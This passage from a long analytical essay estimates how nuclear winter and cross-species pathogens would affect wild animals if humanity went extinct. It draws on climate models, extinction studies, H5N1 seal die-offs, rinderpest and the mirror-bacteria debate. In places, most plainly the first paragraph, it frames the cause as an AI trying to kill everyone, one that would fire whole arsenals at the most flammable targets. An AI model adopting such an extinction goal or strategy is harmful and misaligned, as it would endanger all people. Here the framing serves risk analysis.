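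The committee did not match its war scenarios to amounts of soot. It criticized many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist now, and some for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals when about half was more likely. These criticisms are sensible for modelling a war between governments, but an AI trying to kill everyone would have no reason to hold half the warheads back, and it could aim them at whatever burned best. The worst case is therefore more relevant to human extinction than to military planning, although researchers dispute whether today's weapons could produce 150 Tg of soot.

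### Cold, drought and plant growth on land

Temperatures would start to fall within weeks and reach their lowest after two or three years, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of the modelling. The National Academies cite cooling of 1 to 15 °C for soot injections of 5 to 150 Tg. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, one of the largest in the past century, cooled the world by 0.5 °C, and the strongest volcanic cooling the Academies mention is 2.7 °C. In some scenarios, the drop would exceed that of the last ice age, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), an account of a meeting of scientists and policymakers. Land would cool quickly, while the sea would respond more slowly and could stay cold for decades after the smoke had gone.

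Cold also slows the water cycle. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, but the soil also loses water more slowly. The effect on plants depends on which change is larger and on what limited their growth before. Cold and temperate forests usually have enough water and need warmth, so a shorter growing season would reduce their growth. In grasslands, steppes and deserts, where plants mostly lack water, slower evaporation could leave more in the soil. The committee thought that net primary production might increase in a large fraction of the world's land ecosystems for this reason.

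This is the most surprising claim in the chapter, and the support for it is thin. The claim rests partly on a 1996 comparison by Epstein and colleagues of 296 sites on the Great Plains of North America, which found that plants grew more at cooler sites after allowing for rainfall. But all the sites had normal sunlight, and their plants had adapted to the local temperature. The comparison may be a fair guide to a cooling of a degree or two, though it can hardly represent a sudden drop of 10 °C with more than half the usable light gone and much of the extra water possibly frozen. The committee itself expected regional differences to shrink as wars grew larger. In a war severe enough to threaten every human, an antelope on a dry plain is probably not much safer than a moose in a northern forest.

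### Less food in the sea

Algae drifting near the surface are the base of most ocean food webs. In models, soot injections of 5 to 46.8 Tg reduce total ocean production by 3 to 20 per cent. Losses are much larger in the normally productive subpolar waters of the North Atlantic and North Pacific, where a mid-range injection of 27.3 Tg cuts production by 25 to 50 per cent.

Subpolar algae lose light because smoke blocks the sun and because the cooled surface water becomes dense and mixes deeper, carrying them down to where it is darker. This mixing also brings up nutrients, which would usually help, but the algae have too little light to make much use of them. Harrison and colleagues found that after a 150 Tg injection, the spring and summer growth on which northern seas depend stayed depressed for up to six years. In the Sargasso Sea, a warm, nutrient-poor part of the Atlantic, production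 fell at first but recovered within two years, and the same mixing then supported stronger summer blooms for about five more.

Animals that feed in the far north during its short productive season, including many seabirds, seals and whales, would therefore fare particularly badly. Some of them travel thousands of kilometres to feed there and could find little food when they arrive. Some warm-water animals could have more food after a year or two, if they survived that long and could tolerate the cold.

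Corals and shellfish could struggle to build their skeletons and shells even after the darkness ended. Colder water absorbs more carbon dioxide, which would eventually lower the saturation of aragonite, the mineral corals use to build their skeletons. Lovenduski and colleagues (2020) found that the sea would become slightly less acidic at first, which would help shell-builders, but that saturation would then fall and would not have recovered 15 years after the war. The drop would be especially large in the Caribbean and the western tropical Pacific, where there are many reefs. If corals began to dissolve, the fish that shelter among them would lose their homes.

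### Hunger up the food web

Plant-eaters suffer when plants grow too little to feed them, and predators suffer when their prey becomes scarce. A deer can browse on existing twigs for a while. A wolf might eat well during the first winter, when weak and dead deer are easy to find, then starve in the second. Animals that feed on rotting wood, leaf litter or carcasses have a larger reserve of food, because there would be more dead matter than usual for some time.

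Mammals and birds are at a disadvantage because they burn food to stay warm and need more of it in the cold. A small songbird can starve within days. Larger animals carry enough fat for weeks or months, but none can fast for several years, and most breed too slowly to recover quickly from heavy losses. Many reptiles, amphibians and insects can slow their metabolism and go longer without food. Most deaths would be slow, so nuclear winter would score badly on the measure of suffering while dying, although starvation is already a common cause of death in the wild.

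The models don't estimate animal losses on land, but a hypothetical case suggests the scale. If the number of wild birds halved in the first year and recovered steadily over ten years, the loss would be about 125 billion bird-years, based on the median estimate of 50 billion birds. Even a much milder famine would affect far more animals than the fires.

Many species can survive a bad season as eggs, larvae or seeds, or asleep in burrows. The National Academies point to a cold spell in the drylands of New Mexico, where the temperature fell to −31 °C for a week without changing the abundance or mix of plants, but this is weak evidence about a winter that lasts for years. The committee conceded that nobody knows how long reserves of dormant organisms would last, and expected this to depend on both the severity and the length of the cold. A marmot that has fattened up in summer can sleep through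 one winter, but after a summer without food it would enter the next one thin. An insect species with a one-year life cycle has to breed successfully almost every year unless some of its eggs stay dormant for longer.

### Ultraviolet light after the smoke

Ultraviolet light would become a danger once sunlight returned. Smoke and nitrogen oxides from the war would destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs the most harmful ultraviolet light, though at first the smoke would block some of this light. Bardeen and colleagues (2021) simulated a war that injected 150 Tg of smoke. In their simulation, the smoke clears before the ozone recovers, so ultraviolet light at the surface rises by 10 to 20 per cent about eight years after the war and stays high for roughly four years.

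Smaller wars would produce less smoke to block ultraviolet light, so ultraviolet levels would rise sooner. For a 5 Tg injection, Bardeen's team found a rise of 5 to 10 per cent that lasted two to six years. Mills and colleagues (2014) found summer ultraviolet levels 30 to 80 per cent higher at middle latitudes three years after an injection of the same size. The figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap is still concerning, particularly because the committee found no other study of ultraviolet light after a nuclear war.

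Ultraviolet light damages cells and DNA, but fur, feathers and shade protect many animals. It would probably do the most harm to eggs and larvae in clear, shallow water and to the algae that the larvae eat. The timing of the increase may matter more than its size, because eight years after a large war the surviving fish and frogs would be few and would need good breeding seasons to recover.

### When no farmers are left

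People's response to the cold could also harm wildlife. The committee expected farmers to abandon fields at high latitudes, which would free land for wild species. It also expected people to clear tropical forest to replace those fields, and thought this could harm biodiversity more than the freed land would help it.

The tropical clearing would continue only while people were left to eat the crops. If the war and its winter killed everyone, farming and clearing would end at every latitude. Before then, desperate people could destroy a lot of forest during a famine lasting several years, but they could not keep farming the land for decades. The committee's pessimism about land use therefore doesn't apply to human extinction. After the smoke cleared, there would be far fewer animals, but they would have more land than before the war.

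### Estimates of species loss

In *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, published in Science in 1983, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues argued that a large war could drive a large fraction of the Earth's animals, plants and microorganisms extinct, especially if the cold and darkness reached the Southern Hemisphere. They were particularly worried about tropical forests, because tropical species have little ability to lie dormant through a freeze. Animals in the tropics are therefore not necessarily safer than those in Canada, even though the tropics might cool less.

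Ehrlich's team gave no percentage, but Kunio Kaiho, an earth scientist at Tohoku University, did in *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* (2022). He predicted that 20 to 50 per cent of animal species would die out if people fought a nuclear war, failed to curb greenhouse gases, pollution and deforestation, or did both. If people avoided war and curbed the other three, the loss would be 10 to 15 per cent. The higher range also covers failure to curb those three threats, so it is not an estimate for nuclear war alone.

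Kaiho estimated future species losses from four causes of past extinctions: temperature change, pollution, deforestation and soot in the stratosphere. For each cause, he plotted the severity of past crises against the share of species that died out, then read off the losses that would match the conditions he expected between 2000 and 2500. From soot alone, he estimated that a minor nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would eliminate 10 to 20 per cent of species, and a major war between the United States and Russia 40 to 50 per cent. He then averaged the results for the four causes, using two different sets of weights. Under his most likely course for the other three causes, the average loss was 28 to 31 per cent with a major war and 12 to 14 per cent without any war. Under the worst course for those causes, the average loss with a major war was 43 to 51 per cent.

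Averaging the causes means that adding further harms can lower the expected loss. Suppose that the estimated loss is 45 per cent based on a war's soot and 10 per cent based on each of the other three causes. With equal weights, the average is about 19 per cent, which is less than the estimate for soot alone. The method is easier to defend if each cause is treated as a separate measure of the same overall crisis, since past extinctions usually involved several causes at once. But pollution is a poor indicator of the severity of a catastrophe that kills mainly through darkness and cold.

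For human extinction, Kaiho's figure for soot alone seems more relevant than his averages, because pollution and deforestation would largely stop if humans died out. But the soot figure is weakly supported, because the only past event on his soot graph is the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, so he is in effect scaling down a single disaster. His figures also cover only sea animals and four-limbed land vertebrates, which leaves out insects, the largest group of animal species. An estimate of 40 to 50 per cent is best taken as a sign that very many species could disappear, rather than as a measurement.

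### The impact that killed the dinosaurs

The asteroid impact 66 million years ago is the closest natural parallel to a nuclear winter. Toon calls it physically similar but more extreme, and estimates that about 75 per cent of known species died out. All dinosaurs except a few lines of birds disappeared, as did the flying pterosaurs, the large marine reptiles and the ammonites, relatives of squid that lived in coiled shells. Crocodiles, turtles, frogs and small mammals were among the survivors. Apart from some crocodiles and their relatives, hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived.

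Palaeontologists often use food to explain which animals survived the end-Cretaceous extinction. Large animals needed a lot of it, and those that ate fresh plants, or ate animals that did, lost their supply when plants stopped growing. Animals in rivers and lakes could live partly on dead matter washed in from the land, and small land animals could shelter in burrows and eat insects or seeds. If a nuclear winter worked the same way, elephants, deer and big cats would be in much more danger than rats, frogs and beetles. The parallel isn't perfect, because the late Cretaceous world was warmer than ours and had few animals used to long, hard winters.

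The impact also put far more soot and dust into the air than a nuclear war would. In 2017, Bardeen and colleagues simulated it with 15,000 Tg of soot, a hundred times the worst case for a nuclear war. In their model, there was too little light for photosynthesis for more than a year, and the land cooled by up to 28 °C. Other estimates of the soot are much lower. In 2023, Cem Berk Senel and colleagues attributed much of the darkness to fine rock dust, which they calculated could have stayed in the air for up to 15 years. Nuclear explosions would throw up some soil, but they would not pulverise rock on that scale, and most of the smoke would come from fires.

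After a 150 Tg injection of soot, 40 per cent of the usable light would remain, so photosynthesis would slow in most places but not stop everywhere. This would make a large difference to animals surviving on very little. The asteroid impact also caused harms that a war would not match, including giant waves and sulphur from vaporised rock. The wars that scientists have modelled would therefore probably eliminate fewer than 75 per cent of species, though a war that killed every human through cold and hunger might come closer to that figure.

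### The dispute over soot

All these estimates assume that city fires would put a lot of soot into the stratosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that scientists largely agree on what would happen if the soot got there but disagree about whether it would. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies, including Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock, expect severe cooling. Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are more doubtful.

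Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves and predicted that they would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Robock and Toon objected that the area Reisner's team chose to burn contained too little fuel to represent a dense city. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Reisner's milder outcome with an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people.

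Ross thinks that institutional interests have shaped the argument. The weapons laboratories have reason to deny nuclear winter, because the weapons are much less useful if a successful first strike would freeze and starve the country that launched it. He also accepts that civilian scientists were not politically neutral. But these motives aren't evidence about how high smoke rises. The National Academies mostly avoided choosing between the two groups and listed the uncertainties. Modern buildings may burn differently from those of the 1940s. A blast can put out flames as well as start them, and rubble may smoulder instead of blazing. Rain might wash out much of the soot on its way up.

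ScienceAlert's *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* reports new evidence from Hiroshima, the only known nuclear firestorm, in a 2026 study led by David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley. Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, the navigator of the aircraft that had dropped the bomb wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log. According to a military memorandum, haze, rather than the curve of the Earth, had hidden the cloud, so the top of the smoke must still have been above the horizon. The plane was some 750 kilometres away, flying at about 7.4 kilometres. Allowing for the bending of light, its horizon was about 330 kilometres away, so the smoke would have had to be roughly 12 kilometres high to show above it. Romps's team ran 100,000 simulations to allow for errors and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

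This counts against the view that city fires can't lift smoke very high, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a minimum height for the top of a cloud doesn't show how much soot got there. The British Columbia smoke was already in the stratosphere when it began lifting itself from about the same height to 23 kilometres. The stratosphere begins higher over Hiroshima in summer, so the smoke there would have had to rise further while rain could still remove it.

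Whether the soot rises matters most for animals if nuclear war is only one part of an attack. If Reisner is right, a war followed by a disease or a hunt for survivors might do fairly little harm to wildlife far from the targets. If Robock and Toon are right, the same war would starve animals on every continent. The dispute matters less for the harm to animals when nuclear winter itself kills the last people, because the soot must then have risen. Reisner's result makes this form of human extinction less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm to animals if it happens.

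The evidence for the later links in the chain comes largely from a small group of researchers. Robock and Toon co-wrote all the main papers behind the figures for light, ocean production, acidity and ultraviolet light, including those by Harrison, Coupe, Lovenduski, Bardeen and Mills. The papers therefore can't serve as independent checks on one another, though this isn't evidence of error. Their models were also built to simulate gradual warming, and most cannot combine all the stresses that a war would simultaneously impose on living things. The National Academies asked for more models and a formal comparison between them.

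In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 21 experts to assess the effects of nuclear war. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists ecosystems among the subjects the panel must cover. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that the panel's members include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory. The panel's report is due in 2027, and in November 2026 Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the work as still under way.

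## Pathogens that infect many species

A disease would not dim the sun or freeze the ground, so its direct toll on animals would depend on which species it infected, how often it killed them, and whether it kept circulating after most of its victims had died. A disease that infected seals, antelope or birds as well as people could kill most of a local animal population within weeks, as some natural diseases already have.

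Natural diseases provide the best available evidence, but it is indirect. A pathogen that killed every human would be deadlier to people than any on record, but not necessarily deadlier to other species. H5N1 bird flu kills thousands of seal pups but seldom infects people, so the harm a disease does to one host is weak evidence of the harm it would do to another.

### Why a disease seldom finishes off a species

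Epidemiologists describe the spread of an infection with a number called R₀, the average number of others that one infected animal infects when nearly all of them are still susceptible. As *Experimental evidence of a pathogen invasion threshold* explains, a pathogen can invade a population if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In the simplest model, animals meet more often where they live more densely, so

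R₀ = βND

N is the number of animals per square kilometre, D is how long an infected animal stays infectious, and β measures how easily the infection passes between animals. Setting R₀ to 1 gives the density below which the disease can't keep going:

N_T = 1/(βD)

If 100 deer live on each square kilometre and R₀ is 4, the threshold is 25 deer per square kilometre. Once fewer susceptible deer than that remain, each case leads to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak shrinks. An infection that kills quickly has a short infectious period (D), so it needs a denser population to keep spreading.

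The threshold protects the deer less than it seems to. When their numbers reach 25, many other deer are already infected and will infect more before they die. If every infected deer dies, the fraction s that escapes infection in a single outbreak is the solution of

s = e^(−R₀(1−s))

For an R₀ of 4, about 2 per cent escape infection, which leaves two deer per square kilometre. For an R₀ of 2, about a fifth escape. In both cases, too few hosts remain for the disease to keep spreading, and the survivors can breed. In the model, a disease can therefore kill most of a population without driving it extinct.

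The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial carnivore, shows how much the assumption about density matters. Devils suffer from a contagious facial cancer that spreads when one bites another and passes on living tumour cells. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* sets out the standard epidemiological prediction that the tumour should disappear before the devils do if its spread depends on density, because no other species is likely to carry it. As an invented example, if each sick devil infects two others when the population is at full strength, it will infect only one after the population has halved, and the disease will start to fade.

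But devils bite each other largely during mating, and they may still find mates when few devils are left. If a sick devil bites as many partners as before, it still infects two others at half or a tenth of the original density. N drops out of the formula, so there is no threshold. Epidemiologists call this frequency-dependent transmission, because it depends on the share of animals infected and not on how closely they live. Nobody knew which pattern the tumour followed, so nobody could predict from theory alone whether the devils would survive. They have since evolved rapidly at genes linked to resistance.

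Field evidence for thresholds is also weaker than the textbooks suggest. Even for rabies, which biologists have studied for decades, *Evidence-based control of canine rabies* describes the evidence on density as indirect and somewhat conflicting. The theory has better support from the fact that disease seems to cause few extinctions. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reports no known case of a pathogen restricted to one species wiping out that species. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) cites a count that attributed only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions, less than 4 per cent, to infectious disease.

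That share is probably too low. Two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, apparently disappeared within a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. Traces of a blood parasite common in black rats have been found in museum specimens of the native rats, but only in those collected after the black rats arrived. Without specimens from both before and after the arrival, nobody would have had grounds to suspect a disease, and most extinct species have no such collection.

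### Diseases that outlast their victims

The threshold fails when something other than the dying species keeps the infection going. A reservoir host is a species that carries a pathogen without collapsing and so keeps infecting more vulnerable species. The risk of infection for a susceptible animal then has two parts:

λ = βI + β_R I_R

I is the density of infected animals in the vulnerable species, I_R is the density of infected reservoir animals, and β_R measures how easily the infection passes from them. As the vulnerable species dwindles, transmission within it falls towards zero, but transmission from the reservoir does not. *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* notes that the infection may fade out among the vulnerable animals several times and return from the reservoir. Water, soil or cave walls can also act as a reservoir if the pathogen survives there.

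The chytrid fungus of amphibians attacks the skin of frogs, but it can also survive in tadpoles, which carry it in their mouthparts, and in species that tolerate it. Its spores swim, so it can spread through water. Genetic studies trace the fungus to the Korean peninsula, and trade in amphibians spread it around the world over the past century. Biologists identified it only around the turn of this century, when frogs in the Americas and Australia were already disappearing. Drawing on a 2019 assessment by Ben Scheele and others, McCallum and colleagues report that it has driven more than 70 species extinct and endangered about 500, harming more vertebrate species than any other known pathogen. Some species now show signs of recovery.

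White-nose syndrome, another fungal disease, attacks bats while they hibernate. Since its discovery in North America in 2006, it has wiped out several species locally or across whole regions. The fungus can survive in a cave even when no bats are there, so a cave with few bats is not much safer than a crowded one. Whether a colony persists depends on the temperature and humidity of its cave and on the traits of the species. European bats seem to have lived with the same fungus for thousands of years, which suggests that bats can adapt to it, though perhaps not soon enough to save every North American population.

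Bats, the most numerous wild land mammals, tolerate viruses unusually well. A virus that killed people and many other mammals might therefore not kill bats, but they could keep infecting the other species.

Few pathogens infect a wider variety of mammals than the mite that causes sarcoptic mange. It has nearly wiped out one of the densest wombat populations in Tasmania, badly affected South American vicuñas (wild relatives of the llama) and threatened the last San Joaquin kit foxes in California. Yet the mite lives almost everywhere in the world and has not wiped out mammals as a whole. A long list of hosts shows only which animals can catch a disease, and many of them may survive it.

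Small populations are at risk even without a reservoir, because a few chance deaths can wipe them out. A disease that killed 95 per cent of a species would leave 65,000 animals out of 1.3 million, but only 250 out of 5,000. Callaghan and colleagues estimate that more than a thousand bird species already number fewer than 5,000.

### Bird flu in seals and seabirds

The H5N1 strain that has spread worldwide since 2020 is the best current example of a virus with a broad host range. CBS News' *Avian flu devastates elephant seals in Southern Hemisphere* reports infections in more than 70 mammal species. *Endangered Galápagos sea lions and fur seals* reports that along the coasts of Peru and Chile, the virus caused mass deaths among pelicans, cormorants, Humboldt penguins, sea lions and several kinds of dolphin and porpoise, and scattered cases in otters. More than 30,000 sea lions died in the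 two countries between 2022 and 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H5N1 bird flu found in California elephant seals for the first time* (2026).

Southern elephant seals have suffered worst, and researchers could measure their losses because the seals gather on the same beaches each year to breed. At Punta Delgada in Argentina, about 1 per cent of pups were dead in the early October counts of 2013, 2015 and 2022. *Epidemiological data of an influenza A/H5N1 outbreak in elephant seals in Argentina* records 570 dead pups and 218 living ones there on 10 October 2023. By mid-November only 38 were alive, a loss of 95 per cent. Older juveniles arrived in their usual numbers that month and seemed unaffected. A study led by Ralph Vanstreels of the University of California, Davis, estimated that about 17,000 pups died within a month and that roughly half the adult females disappeared.

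Pup deaths are easier to count than deaths of adults, many of which may die at sea. *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Viruses (HPAIV)* reports that on South Georgia, home of the largest population, the three biggest breeding beaches had 47 per cent fewer breeding females in 2024 than in 2022. Some of the missing females may have skipped a season or bred elsewhere, so the drop is not a direct count of deaths. If the missing females did die, their loss matters more than the loss of one year's pups, because they would have bred for years. Assuming growth of 5 per cent a year and no return of the virus, the number of breeding females would take 13 years to recover.

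The virus has kept spreading, reaching the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean by October 2024. On one beach there, researchers counted more than 270 seal pups and found only 8 alive a few weeks later, according to *Circumpolar spread of avian influenza H5N1 to southern Indian Ocean islands*. Genetic evidence suggests that wild animals carried the virus from the Crozets to Heard Island, 1,800 kilometres away, around August 2025. Scientists surveyed Heard Island's beaches by drone that October and the following January, and estimated that 13,000 of about 17,000 pups had died, according to Xinhua's *Bird flu outbreak linked to mass seal pup deaths* (2026). In February 2026, tests confirmed the virus in seven pups in California, the first cases in northern elephant seals.

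By December 2026 the virus had reached four of the five main populations of southern elephant seal. That year the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, moved the seal from "least concern" to "vulnerable". Australia had confirmed more than 700 outbreaks or cases in wildlife since the virus reached its mainland in June, according to Xinhua's *Elephant seal tracking sheds light on bird flu spread in Southern Ocean* (2026).

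The same article describes a study that analysed the satellite tracks of 791 seals from three remote islands and found only one occasion on which seals from different colonies might have met at sea. Birds are more likely to carry the virus over long distances, which helps explain why isolation did not protect the seals. If so, the virus can reach a new beach regardless of the density of seals, and a colony that has lost most of its pups can be infected again.

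Birds also die in large numbers. *Skuas as sentinels of high pathogenicity avian influenza H5N1* mentions about 3,000 adult black-browed albatrosses found dead on one of the Falkland Islands in the summer of 2023–24. It also notes that no losses comparable to those on the islands further north had occurred in Antarctica itself. Droppings from healthy-looking birds in Antarctica tested negative, even a few metres from infected carcasses. A pathogen that infects many species evidently does not cause equal harm everywhere, and nobody has fully explained the differences.

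The deaths of sea lions in Peru and Chile and of pups in Argentina and on Heard Island total about 60,000. That is too few to notice in a global count of wild mammals, but the virus has pushed a widespread species a step closer to extinction. Its full effect will only become clear over the coming decades, when the missing pups would have been old enough to breed.

### Rinderpest in Africa

Rinderpest, a virus related to measles, shows what happens over a longer period. It infects cloven-hoofed animals, including cattle, buffalo, giraffes and many antelope. A colonial military expedition brought it to the Horn of Africa in 1889, according to *The Odyssey of the African Buffalo*. According to the Mail & Guardian, the virus reached the Atlantic in five years and South Africa within a decade, and Africa's native animals had no immunity.

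The virus killed up to 95 per cent of buffalo, wildebeest and cattle. Kock, Bengis and colleagues write in *African Buffalo and Colonial Cattle* that some wild species disappeared from their former ranges or survived only in small, remote pockets. The mortality figures predate aerial surveys, and the highest may be more accurate for the worst-hit places than for the whole continent. Still, the simple outbreak model predicts losses of about that scale for a lethal infection with an R₀ of 3, which would spare about 6 per cent of the population.

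The herds did not return for about seventy years, although the same model would predict that the virus would burn out and the herds would recover. *Long-term surveys of age structure in 13 ungulate and one ostrich species* describes a very slow recovery of wildebeest and buffalo in the Serengeti, a savanna on the border of Tanzania and Kenya, until rinderpest disappeared from the area in 1963. Cattle were the reservoir, and the virus kept killing wildebeest calves until people vaccinated the cattle. Wildebeest and buffalo then multiplied until 1977. The wildebeest have since levelled off at about 1.3 million, more than four times as many as in the 1950s.

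By a rough calculation, most of the loss came from the decades in which the reservoir kept the wildebeest population from growing back, rather than from the visible deaths in the first outbreak. This assumes that there were also 1.3 million wildebeest before the plague and that it killed 95 per cent of them. If the virus had then vanished and the herd had recovered steadily over 25 years, the loss would have been about 15 million wildebeest-years. Instead the herd was about a million short for some seventy years, a loss of about 70 million wildebeest-years.

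Recovery was uneven across species and places. Buffalo gradually increased during the twentieth century but never regained their earlier numbers across Africa, partly because people took over much of their land. They kept most of their genetic diversity, so even a loss this large need not leave a species inbred.

### Fire, predators and carcasses

The loss of the grazers also changed the vegetation. In *A Disease-Mediated Trophic Cascade in the Serengeti*, Holdo, Sinclair and colleagues (2009) studied records of wildebeest, elephants, rainfall and fire across 25,000 square kilometres from 1960 to 2003. They used photographs taken from the same places in different years to see whether trees were becoming denser, and compared ten statistical models of what drove the changes.

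In the best model, more wildebeest led to less fire and therefore more trees, because wildebeest eat the grass that would otherwise burn and fires kill young trees. The model explained about three-quarters of the variation in both fire and tree growth. When the researchers refitted it using only the tree photographs from after 1980, it still reproduced the loss of trees in the 1960s and 1970s, which models based on elephants or rainfall failed to do.

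The same chain in reverse suggests that when rinderpest killed the grazers in the 1890s, the uneaten grass burned and trees declined. This is an inference, since the records begin seventy years after the crash. Holdo and colleagues also had no direct measurements of grass over the whole area, and much of the evidence linking wildebeest to fire comes from before 1975. But they found no other plausible cause that changed at the right time, and the growing number of people around the park should, if anything, have increased fires.

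*Disease and the Dynamics of Food Webs* (Getz 2009) reports that woody cover increased two- to threefold after the virus was gone. This helped animals that need trees and presumably harmed those that need open grassland. A disease that doesn't infect birds or insects could therefore still harm them by killing the grazers that maintain their habitat.

When disease kills off a species, the predators that eat it go hungry. The Serengeti has more lions and hyenas now that the wildebeest have returned, according to Snapshot Serengeti's *Wildebeest Explosion*. In Spain and Portugal, a viral disease of rabbits contributed heavily to the decline of the Iberian lynx, which depends on rabbits for food. *Disease-mediated bottom-up regulation* describes how foxes and mongooses, which eat a wider range of food, came to dominate, and how foxes can then keep the rabbits from recovering. Blood-sucking insects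 may decline too. Tsetse flies retreated from eastern Zambia after rinderpest killed their hosts, and spread again when wildlife returned.

If a disease kills predators, their prey may increase. After a parvovirus outbreak among the wolves of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, food replaced predation as the main limit on the moose population. Such an outbreak may increase the total years that prey animals live, but its effect on their suffering depends on how starvation compares with being hunted.

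Scavengers benefit from a die-off at first. In Etosha National Park in Namibia, jackals, hyenas and vultures feed on zebras killed by anthrax. After a continental die-off, the extra food would run out within months, leaving more scavengers with fewer carcasses than before. Some scavengers also catch the disease. Skuas, large seabirds that eat carrion and raid nests, die of H5N1 so reliably that researchers use their deaths as an early sign of the virus. Where skuas disappear, carcasses probably remain longer and more penguin eggs and chicks survive, though the outbreaks are too recent to confirm this.

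### Outbreaks with nobody to control them

All these outbreaks happened while people were around to spread disease and to fight it. Traders carried the chytrid fungus between continents, and an army brought rinderpest to Africa. Without ships or aircraft, a pathogen that can't travel with migrating animals might never leave the continent where it started. H5N1 could still spread between continents, because birds carry it across oceans.

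On the other hand, rinderpest stopped killing wildebeest only because people vaccinated cattle, and it was officially eradicated in 2011. Veterinarians in California have begun testing a cattle vaccine on elephant seals. After human extinction nobody would vaccinate animals, and a virus with a reservoir would continue to harm other species until they evolved resistance or the reservoir died out. A reservoir of livestock that could not live without people might die out within weeks, but cattle that survived and ran wild could keep a virus circulating for as long as they lived near their wild relatives.

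Disease can also make another catastrophe worse. Most saiga, an antelope of central Asia, carry *Pasteurella* bacteria, usually without becoming ill. In unusually hot and humid weather, the bacteria have killed up to 60 per cent of the species. If an attack on humans also disrupted the climate, some animals might die of infections they had carried harmlessly.

### Mirror bacteria

Every natural pathogen has a limited host range because it evolved alongside particular animals and their defences. Mirror bacteria might have no such history. Many of life's molecules occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, while DNA is right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form. Scientists have made some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

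In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against making mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper in Science with 38 signatories. They could not rule out that such a bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Several of the signatories had once hoped to create mirror organisms, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

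They argue that because living things recognise one another by the shape of their molecules, immune systems might miss much of a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and amoebae that normally keep bacteria in check. A virus has to fit particular molecules on a cell before it can enter, which limits the species it can infect. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* explains that bacteria don't need such a fit. Being distantly related to an infected species might therefore offer little protection. If mirror bacteria could live in soil and water, no density threshold would save a dwindling species, just as none protects frogs from chytrid.

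Whether the bacteria kill plants might matter even more to animals than the animals' own immunity. An animal that could resist the bacteria would still go hungry if the bacteria killed the plants it ate. Starvation could then move up the food web as it would in a nuclear winter, but with no definite end, whereas a nuclear winter ends once the smoke clears.

There are serious reasons for doubt. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients in nature, so it would start at a disadvantage and might grow only in a few rich habitats. British government science advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to the Russian-language kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The disagreement is therefore about whether such an organism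 could get enough nutrients inside an animal and do damage there, as well as whether it could hide from the immune system. No experiment has tested a whole mirror organism, and a conclusive test would require creating one, which the scientists want to prevent. Adamala's group argued that even a mirror bacterium with a narrower host range and a few suitable ecosystems could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm.

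The policy response began unusually early. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, or less with enough money and effort. It saw a chance for agreement because banning them would seem to mean giving up few benefits. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned of potentially catastrophic consequences. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, proposed that the United States work with China and other scientific powers to stop anyone from creating it. They argued that rules written after someone first succeeds might come too late to contain it. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore that September to discuss mirror life.

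The remaining dispute is over which research to restrict. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful, long-lasting drugs, and most proposals would allow work on them. In 2025, John Evans and colleagues suggested that researchers agree on points at which to stop and think. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replied that this proposal would suit legitimate scientists but took too little account of people who intend harm.

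### From a few relatives to much of animal life

After a pathogen that infected only humans, the least harmful to wild animals would be one that also infected our close relatives. Diseases can be limited to related species. Rinderpest, for example, devastated cloven-hoofed animals but did not infect lions or elephants. A human disease with a similar pattern might kill apes and monkeys. The deaths would be few relative to the world's animal population, but apes are scarce and breed slowly, so several species could go extinct.

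H5N1 suggests that a pathogen can harm a wider range of species, but unevenly. The 70 or so mammals known to have caught it are under 2 per cent of mammal species, though undetected infections must add to that. Some species lost most of a year's young, while others lost only a few individuals. The chytrid fungus did more damage within a single class of animals, harming about 500 amphibian species. It is the best evidence that one disease can cause dozens of extinctions, but it has not caused comparable losses among mammals, birds or fish. A virus that killed most members of every vertebrate group would have no known precedent.

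Only something like a mirror bacterium could plausibly infect most animals, and the case that it could rests on biological reasoning about an organism that does not exist. Even a disease that killed every wild mammal and bird would not directly harm the tiny soil animals that far outnumber them. How those soil animals fared would depend on what happened to the plants and dead matter they live on.

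## Deliberate damage to climate and ecosystems

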